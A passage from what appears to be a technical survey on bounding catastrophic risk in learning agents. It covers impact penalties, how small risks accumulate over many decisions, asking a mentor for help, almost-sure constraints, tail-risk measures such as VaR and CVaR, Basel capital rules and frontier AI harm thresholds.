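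If the safe default never causes a loss and a large enough weight always makes the agent choose that default, the long-run average loss is at most the target, even if an adversary picks the situations. No one has to guess the weight in advance. But a target of 0.01 allows about 10,000 losses of size 1 in a million decisions. Like the multiplier, the weight falls during long safe periods. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions for those.

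### What a larger weight or a different baseline can fix

Defenders of impact penalties can reply that the penalties were never meant to prevent rare accidents. Lindner and colleagues define the side effects they study as those that remain even if the agent follows the best possible policy for its reward. A vase on the shortest path breaks every time, so a small probability does not shrink the expected penalty for breaking it. The same is true of an AI that plans to seize resources, because the plan would almost certainly change the world. An expected penalty can work well against this kind of harm.

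A larger penalty weight also deters some actions that cause rare losses. It barely interferes with the agent's task when ordinary actions hardly change the penalty and dangerous ones, such as firing a weapon, are unusual. When ordinary actions carry a noticeable penalty, the agent stops doing its task. In SafeLife, raising AUP's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

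Researchers disagree about how safely a designer can find the right penalty weight. Turner and colleagues' gridworld results suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower the weight a million times with no effect, and then the agent might go straight from inaction to danger on the next step.

Changing the baseline solves different problems. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. An agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The penalty can miss a rare risk for the same reason. If doing nothing has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, AUP does not penalise an action for having the same chance. With a safer baseline, such as staying on the road, the penalty would count both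 harms, although Lindner and colleagues consider designing such baselines for continuous control an open problem. Even with a perfect baseline, a small chance of disaster still gets a small penalty, and the penalty still has a ceiling.

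## Counting repeated decisions and harm that cannot be undone

A small penalty can be reasonable for one decision with a small chance of disaster. But a deployed system makes many decisions, and a single disaster can cause permanent harm. To judge a per-decision bound, we need to know how much harm it allows over the system's whole working life.

### How small chances accumulate

Suppose each decision has a chance p of causing a catastrophe if none has happened yet. The chance of making n decisions without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

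| Chance per decision | Over 100 decisions | Over 10,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The formula holds even if the decisions are not independent, because p is the chance of catastrophe at each decision given that none has happened so far. If we know only the overall chance at each decision, regardless of what came before, the total chance of catastrophe could be almost anything. For example, 10,000 decisions might each have an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. If all the risk comes from a flaw that affects one system in 10,000 and makes every decision by that system catastrophic, the total chance is still 1 in 10,000. If exactly one of the 10,000 decisions, chosen at random, is fatal, a catastrophe is certain.

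The total chance of harm is at most the sum of the individual decisions' chances, so the sum is a safe upper limit even when nobody knows how the decisions are related. However, the sum covers only harm that a single decision triggers. Correlated actions can also cause harm jointly, as in Taylor's trading example.

### Dividing a risk budget over time

To keep the lifetime chance of catastrophe at or below δ, a designer can give each decision its own risk limit so that the limits add up to δ. An even split over n decisions allows δ/n each, which is 1 in a million when δ = 1% and n = 10,000. The split can also be uneven. If the benefit of a decision grows with the square root of its risk limit, a decision with twice the stakes should get four times the limit.

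An even split fails when there is no fixed end date, because any constant chance above zero eventually makes a catastrophe certain. The limits have to shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to stay within δ. One schedule that works limits the chance of catastrophe from the t-th decision to δ/(t(t + 1)). Each term equals δ/t − δ/(t + 1), so successive terms cancel and the sum is exactly δ. With δ = 1%, the first decision may have a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the 100th about 1 in a million and the 10,000th about 1 in 10 billion. A limit of 0.01/t shrinks too slowly, because it allows the chance of at least one catastrophe to reach about 13% over a million decisions and to approach certainty as the decisions continue.

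Few systems could keep becoming safer at the required rate. An operator can instead authorise a fixed number of decisions and then review the system, but the risk still accumulates with each renewal. If each period carries a 1% chance of irreversible harm, the chance of such harm over seventy periods is about 50%.

### A bet that grows on average and shrinks in practice

When gains and losses compound, the average outcome can also differ from the typical one, even if no single loss is total. The physicist Ole Peters uses a repeated coin toss in which heads raises a gambler's wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. Mean wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. The table starts from a wealth of 100.

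| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.01% |

After 100 rounds, more than half of the mean comes from gamblers who have thrown at least 71 heads, about one in 62,000.

Peters calls a quantity *ergodic* if its average over time equals its expected value, which is different from the reinforcement-learning sense used in the first section. Wealth in the coin toss is not ergodic in Peters's sense. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that expected values are meaningful only for ergodic quantities or for large groups, and that a single decision-maker has no access to a group. They propose judging a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time. This means maximising the average logarithm of the growth factor when gains and losses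 multiply, and the average change when they add. For the coin toss, the average logarithm is about −0.053. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, call the positive expected value misleading for the individual gambler because it reflects the fortunes of an infinite collection of other gamblers.

Economists object that expected utility theory never made the assumption Peters criticises. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) point out in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that it applies to a choice one person makes once, with nothing to average over. In a repeated gamble, the theory should apply to final wealth, not to each round separately. A gambler whose utility is the logarithm of final wealth would therefore also refuse the coin toss.

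Doctor and colleagues also give a case where choosing the higher growth rate is a mistake. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each run for three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by 10^(−200,000), so it ends at $10 million more than 99.9% of the time. A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare loss has such a large negative logarithm. If that loss were total, its logarithm would be minus infinity, and B's growth rate would be minus infinity whether the chance of ruin was 1 in a billion or 1 in 2.

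The economists' point about final outcomes matters more for a safety guarantee than the choice between the two theories. An expected cost can account for repeated decisions if it covers the system's whole life. For example, the cost could be 1 if a catastrophe ever happens and 0 otherwise.

### Learning guarantees that assume mistakes are recoverable

Guarantees for systems that learn while operating usually limit *regret*, the gap between the learner's total payoff and that of a good fixed policy. The standard aim is for average regret per step to approach zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by this measure. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, the learner's chance of surviving all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

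Regret can also hide permanent damage because it often compares policies from the state the learner has already reached. In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) study language-model systems that repeatedly choose between prompts and sets of parameters. They construct a case with two options and a persistent state, where switching no longer helps once an early choice has spoiled the state. The learner therefore has zero regret on its own history, yet it loses T − 1 more over T rounds than if it had used one fixed option from the start. Their positive guarantees assume that choices stop affecting losses after a bounded number of rounds, which excludes irreversible harm.

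The need to explore makes this worse. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that must eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. To meet that standard, an agent has to keep trying everything, in case something better has appeared. If it keeps getting opportunities to take at least some fixed chance of destroying itself, it will eventually be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless near-maximal rewards can last forever, such an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to reach the situations in which it could be destroyed. An agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

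### Asking a mentor for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of payoffs with a product. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of surviving all T steps, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

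regret = Π μ_t(mentor's action) − Π μ_t(agent's action).

This total must approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, because we can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

Their impossibility result, Theorem 4.1, shows that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret approaches 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into sections and makes a different action safe in each, so help in one section is useless in the next.

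Suppose a million inputs fall evenly across 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times learns about at most a tenth of the sections and guesses in the rest. About half of its guesses are wrong, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, which leaves a survival chance of about 1 in 77,000, even though no single mistake has a risk above 1 in 20,000.

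Theorem 5.2 is the positive result, and it needs two main assumptions:

- *The mentor's policy is learnable.* It belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough, by standard measures of complexity, for an ordinary learner to predict. For some classes, the inputs must also not concentrate too heavily in any small region.
- *Safety carries over to similar inputs.* If the mentor would take some action for input x′, taking that action for input x is at most L times the distance between x and x′ worse than taking the mentor's action for x. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.

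The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It queries the mentor at random times, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. Mistakes are infrequent because of the learnability assumption, and each is small because the algorithm queries the mentor on unfamiliar inputs. As T grows, both the regret and the fraction of steps with a query approach zero.

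Regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help may both fall slowly. If n numbers describe each input, then over T steps regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps with n = 1 gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 requests. With n = 10, regret is 0.52 and there are about 720,000 requests, so the agent asks for help on most steps and still has only a weak guarantee.

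The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, much as a quantilizer's is relative to its reference distribution. A mentor with a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a 63% chance of causing at least one over a million steps, and an agent could have the same chance with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

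In the 2024 model, the agent only has to survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires it to earn reward, in an environment that is never reset and where some actions cannot be undone. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem: one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and an agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell which is which. Regret is now measured against the rewards the mentor would have earned on its own path, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

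The extension proves that if an algorithm's total risk of irreparable mistakes goes to zero in the earlier model, its average regret goes to zero in the new one. Theorem 10 gives an algorithm whose total regret and number of requests both grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10 and a million steps, each is about 530,000, again ignoring constant factors. The method also needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem, and the paper states that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

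### The value of waiting

Asking for help is one way to learn more before taking an irreversible step, and delaying the step is another. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that postponing an irreversible investment can be worthwhile when new information may arrive, even if waiting has a cost.

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's files could permanently delete an old archive. Storage costs 10 a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that the company will need the archive in the second year, and it will find out at the start of that year. If the company does need the archive, it will be worth 150.

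| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete now | 0 |
| Commit to keeping it for both years | 0.1 × 150 − 20 = −5 |
| Keep it for a year, then decide | −10 + 0.1 × (150 − 10) = 4 |

An agent that compares only the first two plans deletes the archive. Waiting is better because the company can avoid the second year's storage cost if it turns out not to need the files. The *option value* of being able to decide later is 9, the difference between the last two plans. All three figures are expected values, with no added risk aversion. The agent would go wrong if its cost function counted storage and immediate damage but left out lost options.

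Waiting is sometimes the wrong choice. If storage cost more than about 13.6 a year, the agent should delete the archive at once, and if the news could arrive only after the second year, there would be no option value. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for waiting holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it can fail when people strongly resist moving consumption from one period to another. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* observes that most business investment is hard to reverse but possible to delay, so it often meets the basic conditions.

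### Constraints that must hold with probability one

A designer can go further and require that an episode's total cost never exceed the budget, except in cases with probability zero:

P(C ≤ d) = 1.

To meet this requirement without giving up all damaging actions, a policy generally has to keep track of the damage it has already done. In the first section's example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, the agent can either earn reward by doing a unit of damage or end the episode. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy takes the damaging action five times and then ends the episode. If a policy's choices depend only on the current state, which doesn't record past damage, it has to end the episode immediately to guarantee that it stays within the limit.

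The solution is to add the unspent budget to the state. The paper also shows how to calculate the smallest budget k(s, a) with which an agent in state s can safely take action a:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

Here damage is 1 if that move can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The formula uses only whether an outcome is possible, so a 1 in a billion chance counts as much as an even chance. A robot that must cross three icy steps, each with a 1 in a billion chance of a damaging slip, needs a budget of 3, although its expected damage is only 3 in a billion. If every slip sends it back to the start, no finite budget is enough.

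Such a constraint is impossible to satisfy if every policy has some chance, however small, of exceeding the budget. For example, no driving software can guarantee that a tyre will never burst. If random disturbances have no upper limit, as with the normal distribution, even standing still may not be safe with probability one.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a wrapper for existing learning algorithms. The wrapper gives the learner its remaining budget as an input and, once that budget falls below zero, replaces the ordinary task cost with an infinite one. If some policy has a finite expected cost under this rule, the best such policy also solves the original problem and satisfies the constraint. If none does, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so a policy with a 1 in a billion chance of violation is scored the same as one that is certain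 to violate the constraint.

In practice, Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty, which allows the learner to compare such policies but turns the rule back into a limit on an average. With a penalty of 200 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted penalty for a violation is at most 20,000. A 1 in a million chance of a violation therefore adds at most 0.02 to the expected cost, which a small gain on the task can offset. Raising the penalty helped only up to a point in their tests on a simulated double pendulum. Violations became rarer as the penalty rose from 0 to 100, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large numbers disrupted training.

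The method still did better than limits on mean cost. On a pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms with the wrapper stayed within a budget of 30 in every test episode, while the versions that constrained average cost sometimes exceeded it. On the double pendulum, two mean-constrained learners met their limit by averaging low costs from some starting positions with high costs from others. Each method was tested on 100 episodes for each of five training runs, and even 500 episodes without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. On a harder navigation task, a few episodes went over budget even with the wrapper, and Tetteh and Fleming's similar method did not make the tail safe on PointGoal1. The wrapper also does not prevent violations during training.

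Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the same idea to text. Their system, InferenceGuard, tracks a safety state as a language model writes and steers the answer without changing the model's weights. They guarantee that answers are safe with a probability approaching one, but over millions of answers, even a small gap from one could allow many unsafe answers.

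Even when a catastrophe is always possible, a designer can require the system to stay within a risk budget δ with probability one. The system adds up the estimated chance of catastrophe at each decision and stops before the total exceeds δ. If the estimates are correct, the lifetime chance of catastrophe is at most δ, even if the system adapts its later decisions to earlier events. If every estimate is ten times too low, the limit on that chance is 10δ.

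## Choosing a tail-risk measure

A requirement that total cost never exceed a budget can be impossible to meet, while a limit on the mean cost can still allow a disaster. Other *risk measures* fall between these two. They are formulas that reduce the distribution of costs to one number that a designer can limit. The formula and its tail fraction α determine which disasters the limit can rule out.

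### The candidates

In the table, VaR(u) is the value at risk for a tail fraction u, so the worst hundredth of episodes begins at VaR(0.01).

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out | Finite for a heavy-tailed cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | VaR(α) | the size of costs beyond that point | always |
| CVaR | average of VaR(u) for u from 0 to α | differences within the tail, and everything outside it | if the mean is finite |
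| Spectral measure | ∫ w(u) · VaR(u) du, for u from 0 to 1 | depends on the weights w | if the mean is finite and w has an upper limit |
| Entropic measure | (1/t) · log E[e^(tC)], for a chosen t > 0 | nothing, but the result depends heavily on t | never |
| Entropic VaR | lowest value of (1/t) · log(E[e^(tC)]/α) over all t > 0 | most differences outside the extreme tail when α is small | never |
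| Worst case | smallest x with P(C > x) = 0 | how likely the worst outcome is | never |
| Stochastic dominance | P(C > x) ≤ P(C_ref > x) for every x | whether the reference policy is safe | needs no finite value |

VaR is always finite because it depends only on where the tail begins. For a Pareto cost with index a > 1, CVaR is a/(a − 1) times VaR, which is twice VaR when a = 2 and 11 times VaR when a = 1.1. When θ = 1 and a = 0.7, VaR for the worst 1% is about 720, but CVaR is infinite.

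The entropic measure exponentiates costs before averaging them, so large costs dominate the average. It is close to the mean when t is small and approaches the worst case as t grows. Entropic VaR requires a choice of α instead of t. *Entropic Value-at-Risk parity for tempered stable returns* (2026) restricts the search over t to values for which E[e^(tC)] is finite. For a heavy-tailed cost, no positive t meets this condition, so both entropic measures are infinite.

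CVaR, entropic VaR and the worst case each equal the highest mean cost that an adversary could produce by making bad outcomes more likely. For CVaR, the adversary can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1/α, as in the quantilizer's bound. For entropic VaR, *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) limits the KL divergence from the original distribution to log(1/α), or about 3 nats for α = 0.05. For the worst case, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst possible outcomes. An entropic VaR limit therefore fails under heavy tails, as a KL penalty does, because a tiny divergence can produce an enormous mean.

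### Policies A, B and C under each measure

Policy A always costs 10, B costs 100 one time in ten, and C costs 10 million one time in a million.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| VaR, worst 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR, worst 5% | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| CVaR, worst one in a million | 10 | 100 | 10 million |
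| Spectral, linear weights | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Entropic, t = 0.01 | 10 | 15.9 | about 9,998,600 |
| Entropic VaR, worst 10% | 10 | 100 | about 2.03 million |
| Worst case | 10 | 100 | 10 million |

At α = 0.1, the worst 10% of outcomes, VaR makes A look like the most dangerous policy because B and C have zero cost at least 90% of the time. VaR can also jump when α changes slightly. B's VaR is 0 at α = 0.1 and 100 at any smaller α.

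CVaR at the worst 10% does not distinguish B from C. The linear spectral measure, whose weights fall steadily from 2 for the worst outcome to 0 for the best, barely separates them. Entropic VaR separates them much more clearly at the same α, because a KL limit of 2.3 nats lets the adversary raise the probability of C's loss from one in a million to about 20%.

The entropic measure also separates B from C at t = 0.01, but the right t depends on the scale of the costs. At t = 0.000001, C's value falls to about 21,800 and B's value almost equals B's mean.

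Software that computes CVaR needs care with costs like C's, where many episodes have exactly the same cost. With v for VaR(α), the definition in Acerbi and Tasche becomes, for costs,

CVaR = (1/α) · [E[C · 1(C ≥ v)] − v · (P(C ≥ v) − α)],

where 1(C ≥ v) is 1 if the cost is at least v and 0 otherwise. For C at the worst 10%, v is 0, so the CVaR is 10/0.1 = 100. A common shortcut averages every episode that costs at least v, which here includes all of them and gives 10. Averaging only those that cost more than v gives 10 million.

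### The coherence axioms

In the late 1990s, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms for a sensible risk measure, and called a measure *coherent* if it satisfied them all. They had banks' reserves in mind. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, states the axioms for losses. Writing ρ for the measure, and X and Y for two costs:

- *Subadditivity:* ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Combining two risks never produces more than the sum of their separate risks.
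- *Positive homogeneity:* ρ(kX) = k · ρ(X) for any k > 0. Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- *Monotonicity:* if X never exceeds Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- *Translation:* ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) + k for any constant k. Adding a certain cost of 5 adds 5 to the risk.

VaR is not subadditive, so it can penalise diversification. Suppose a company can run its service on one AI model, with a 4% chance of a failure that costs 2,000. It could instead split the service between two models that fail independently, each with a 4% chance of a failure that costs 1,000. Both plans have a mean cost of 80, but splitting cuts the chance of losing 2,000 from 4% to 0.16%.

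At the worst 5%, the single model has a VaR of 0, because it fails less than 5% of the time. The split service has a VaR of 1,000, because the chance of at least one failure is 7.84%. A company that limited VaR to 500 would have to choose the single model. But the split service has the lower CVaR, at 1,032 compared with 1,600 for the single model. If the two failures could never coincide, the split service's CVaR would be 1,000. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) gives the same figures of 1,000 and 1,600 in an example with two assets.

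Subadditivity also matters when different teams are responsible for different parts of a system. Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank whose branches each hold enough capital for their own risk. If the risk measure is subadditive, the regulator knows that the branches' combined capital is enough for the whole bank. VaR doesn't guarantee this. If 25 independent subsystems each have a 4% chance of failure, each has a VaR of zero at the 5% level, but the chance that at least one fails is 64%.

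For costs with an infinite mean, however, VaR's penalty on diversification can be justified. Splitting a Pareto cost with tail index a evenly between two independent systems multiplies the chance of a very large total by about 2^(1−a). This halves the chance when a = 2 but raises it by about 23% when a = 0.7. CVaR is infinite with or without the split when a = 0.7, so it cannot help the designer choose.

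The entropic measure is not coherent, as *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, but entropic VaR is. Doubling every cost of policy B raises its entropic measure at t = 0.01 from 15.9 to 49.4, which violates positive homogeneity, the coherence axiom that requires the measure to double too. Rockafellar mentions doubts about whether that axiom is appropriate, and some designers may want risk to grow faster than the loss.

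Monotonicity is harder to give up. Rockafellar points out that adding a multiple of the variance to the mean, a long-standing practice in finance, violates it. If the multiple is 1, policy B scores 910, while a policy that always costs 100 scores 100.

*Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) proves that a spectral measure is coherent exactly when its weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and never give a worse outcome less weight than a milder one. CVaR meets all three conditions because it weights the worst fraction α of outcomes equally and gives the rest no weight. VaR violates the third because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on worse outcomes.

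The mean satisfies all four coherence axioms, so coherence alone does not make a measure suitable for safety. Rockafellar therefore also considers requiring the risk of any uncertain cost to exceed its mean.

### Matching α to the harm

Suppose a disaster has probability p and costs L, and all other episodes cost nothing. CVaR equals L if α is at most p. If α is larger, the tail also includes harmless episodes, which lower CVaR to pL/α. In that case, a limit of ℓ on CVaR allows any disaster with pL ≤ αℓ, just as a limit of αℓ on expected cost would.

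A CVaR limit on the worst 10% of outcomes treats a one-in-a-million disaster much as a limit on the mean does. CVaR reflects the full size of such a disaster only if the tail fraction α is one in a million or less.

Designers can also measure cost over a longer period. Suppose each policy runs for a million independent episodes a year, and their costs add up. The mean yearly cost is 10 million for all three. The CVaR for the worst tenth of years is 10 million for A and about 10.05 million for B, but about 30.4 million for C, because some years contain two or more disasters. An α of 0.1 is now small enough to separate C from the others, since C has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a year.

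A very small α has the opposite weakness. At any α of 0.1 or less, B has the same CVaR as a policy that costs 100 in every episode. Their means differ, so a designer may want to limit both the mean and the CVaR.

The mean and CVaR can also be combined into a single measure, because any weighted average of coherent measures is coherent. With a weight of 0.9 on the mean and 0.1 on the CVaR for the worst one in a million outcomes, A scores 10, B scores 19, the policy that always costs 100 scores 100, and C scores about one million. Acerbi builds spectral measures this way, by averaging CVaRs at different levels. In his view, financial arguments alone cannot determine the right weights, which express an investor's own attitude to risk.

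The worst case needs no α, but *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) observes that it ignores every feature of the distribution except the worst outcome. Policy C would get the same rating if the loss of 10 million became a thousand times rarer or happened in every episode.

### Limiting the tail through the mean

A strict enough budget on the mean can guarantee any CVaR limit. The worst fraction α of episodes contributes α · CVaR to the mean, and the others contribute at least zero, so α · CVaR ≤ E[C], or

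CVaR ≤ E[C] / α.

Keeping the mean at or below αℓ is enough to keep CVaR at or below ℓ. A similar bound holds for every spectral measure with bounded weights, because the measure is at most the largest weight times the mean. For linear weights the largest weight is 2, which is why C scores only 20.

If at most a fraction α of episodes has any cost under every policy the learner might choose, the two constraints are identical and the guarantee does not reduce performance. The guarantee can reduce performance substantially when modest costs are common.

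Suppose a robot can take a safe road with a reward of 10 and no cost, or a shortcut with a reward of 30 and a certain cost of 20. Under a CVaR limit of 25 for the worst tenth of trips, it can always take the shortcut and earn 30. A mean budget of 2.5 guarantees the same limit, but it allows the shortcut on only one trip in eight, which reduces the average reward to 12.5. The CVaR is still 20, because the worst tenth of trips all use the shortcut.

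A designer can start with a mean budget of αℓ and raise it while measured CVaR stays within the limit. Some of Tetteh and Fleming's simulated robots met a CVaR limit of 25 on the worst tenth of outcomes with mean budgets of 5 or 10. Above αℓ, however, the inequality no longer guarantees that the limit holds, so the designer is relying on the measurements.

### Comparing a policy with a reference

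Stochastic dominance requires the new policy to be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given cost level. Equivalently, its VaR must be no higher at any u. Every measure in the first table is then at least as good under the new policy as under the reference, so the designer does not have to choose one. The comparison also makes sense when the mean is infinite.

Many pairs of policies fail this test in both directions. For example, C is less likely than B to cost anything, but more likely to cost over 100, so neither dominates the other. Two policies with the same finite mean can satisfy the condition only if their cost distributions are identical. A designer must also check the condition in the far tail, where there may be no data. The test is also easy to pass if the reference policy is dangerous.

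Chittepu and colleagues relax the condition by requiring only a set total of weighted improvements over the reference model. They prove that

reduction in the spectral measure = weighted improvements − weighted deteriorations.

If the required amount is 10, a model that improves by 12 at some percentiles and worsens by 30 at others meets the requirement, even though its risk rises by 18. The guarantee therefore holds only if the worsening disappears. Chittepu and colleagues report that the worsening typically approaches zero towards the end of training.

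Of the seven sets of weights tested, CVaR weights did best, with 97% safe answers compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Four other sets that favoured the worst answers reached 94% to 96%. Uniform weights, which correspond to the mean, gave 92%, and weights concentrated around one percentile, as in VaR, gave 88%.

This order fits the theory, but each figure averages only three training runs, and the VaR results had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. When another language model compared the two methods' answers to a separate set of adversarial prompts, it preferred the VaR version's in 39.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 31.8%.

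### How bank regulators measure tail risk

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, used to base capital requirements for trading on VaR at the 99th percentile (α = 0.01). Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall at 97.5% (α = 0.025). The weaknesses it listed included VaR's failure to capture tail risk and the incentive the existing rules gave banks to take on such risk.

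The Basel Committee expected 97.5% expected shortfall to capture a broadly similar amount of risk to 99% value-at-risk. For a normal distribution it does, since value-at-risk is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and expected shortfall is 2.34. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 2, value-at-risk is 10 and expected shortfall is 12.6. With a tail index of 1.1, they are about 66 and 315.

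The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, use different measures for different purposes:

- For ordinary market risk, banks calculate expected shortfall at 97.5% every day. They calibrate it to the 12 months in which their current portfolio would have lost the most, searching back to at least 2007.
- For risks with too little data to model, they use a stress scenario at least as cautious as that. If the supervisor accepts none of a bank's scenarios, the bank must use the maximum possible loss.
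- For the risk that a borrower defaults, they still use VaR, at 99.9% over one year.
- To check their models against actual results, they use daily VaR at 99%.

The committee acknowledges that standard tests against past results cannot properly validate the default model, since a loss above the 99.9% annual level should occur only about once in 1,000 years. Banks must rely more on stress tests and other indirect checks. These must go beyond events that have already happened. An AI developer concerned about one-in-a-million disasters has a similar problem.

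The rules also limit how much banks can benefit from diversification. A bank calculates expected shortfall for its whole portfolio, then separately for each broad class of risk, and averages the first figure with the sum of the others. If the whole portfolio's figure is 100 and the separate figures add up to 160, the result is 130. The committee's reason, given in 2013, was that estimated correlations are very unstable and diversification can disappear in a crisis. Subadditivity guarantees that the whole portfolio's figure is no larger than the sum, but it doesn't guarantee that the correlations used to calculate that figure are right.

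Adoption has been slow. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the proposal had no deadline. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reported in September that BMO and UBS, already under the new rules, had chosen the regulators' standard formulas over their own models. The European Union's reforms were not yet final in December, when *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) described dealers' requests for more credit for diversification.

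### Thresholds for frontier AI

Rules for the most capable AI models have tended to specify a size of harm but no tail fraction. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The European Union's 2025 code of practice called for developers to define their own risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do.

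None of these texts set a maximum probability for such harm. A developer could limit that probability with a mean budget, by counting each incident above the threshold as a cost of 1, but would still have to decide what probability is acceptable.

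## Deciding whether to change the risk measure or the cost function

A tail-risk measure changes how a guarantee combines the possible costs. A designer can instead keep the average and assign higher costs to catastrophes. Decision theorists disagree about which approach is right, and engineers who set limits on industrial accidents have had a similar argument.

### The case for keeping the average

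In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if minimising the average of some number attached to each outcome. For harms, we can call that number the outcome's *disutility*. The axioms are:

- *Completeness:* of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
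- *Continuity:* if Y lies between X and Z in preference, some random mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Independence:* someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same holds for any other odds.

Disutility already includes the person's dislike of large losses, so its average needs no further correction for risk. On this view, a bound on expected cost fails only if the cost measures disutility poorly or someone misestimates the average. But the theorem does not justify averaging whatever cost is easiest to count, such as dollars lost or steps spent above a speed limit.

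A steeper cost function expresses a stronger aversion to large losses. The table shows the average disutility of the three policies from the first section, which all have a mean cost of 10.

| Disutility of a cost c | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| c² | 100 | 1,000 | 100 million |
| c³ | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ |

A and B meet a limit of 1,000 on the mean squared cost, and C does not. By Markov's inequality, the limit also keeps the chance of losing 10 million or more at or below 1 in 100 billion. The entropic measure from the previous section works the same way, because it ranks policies in the same order as the average of e^(tC).

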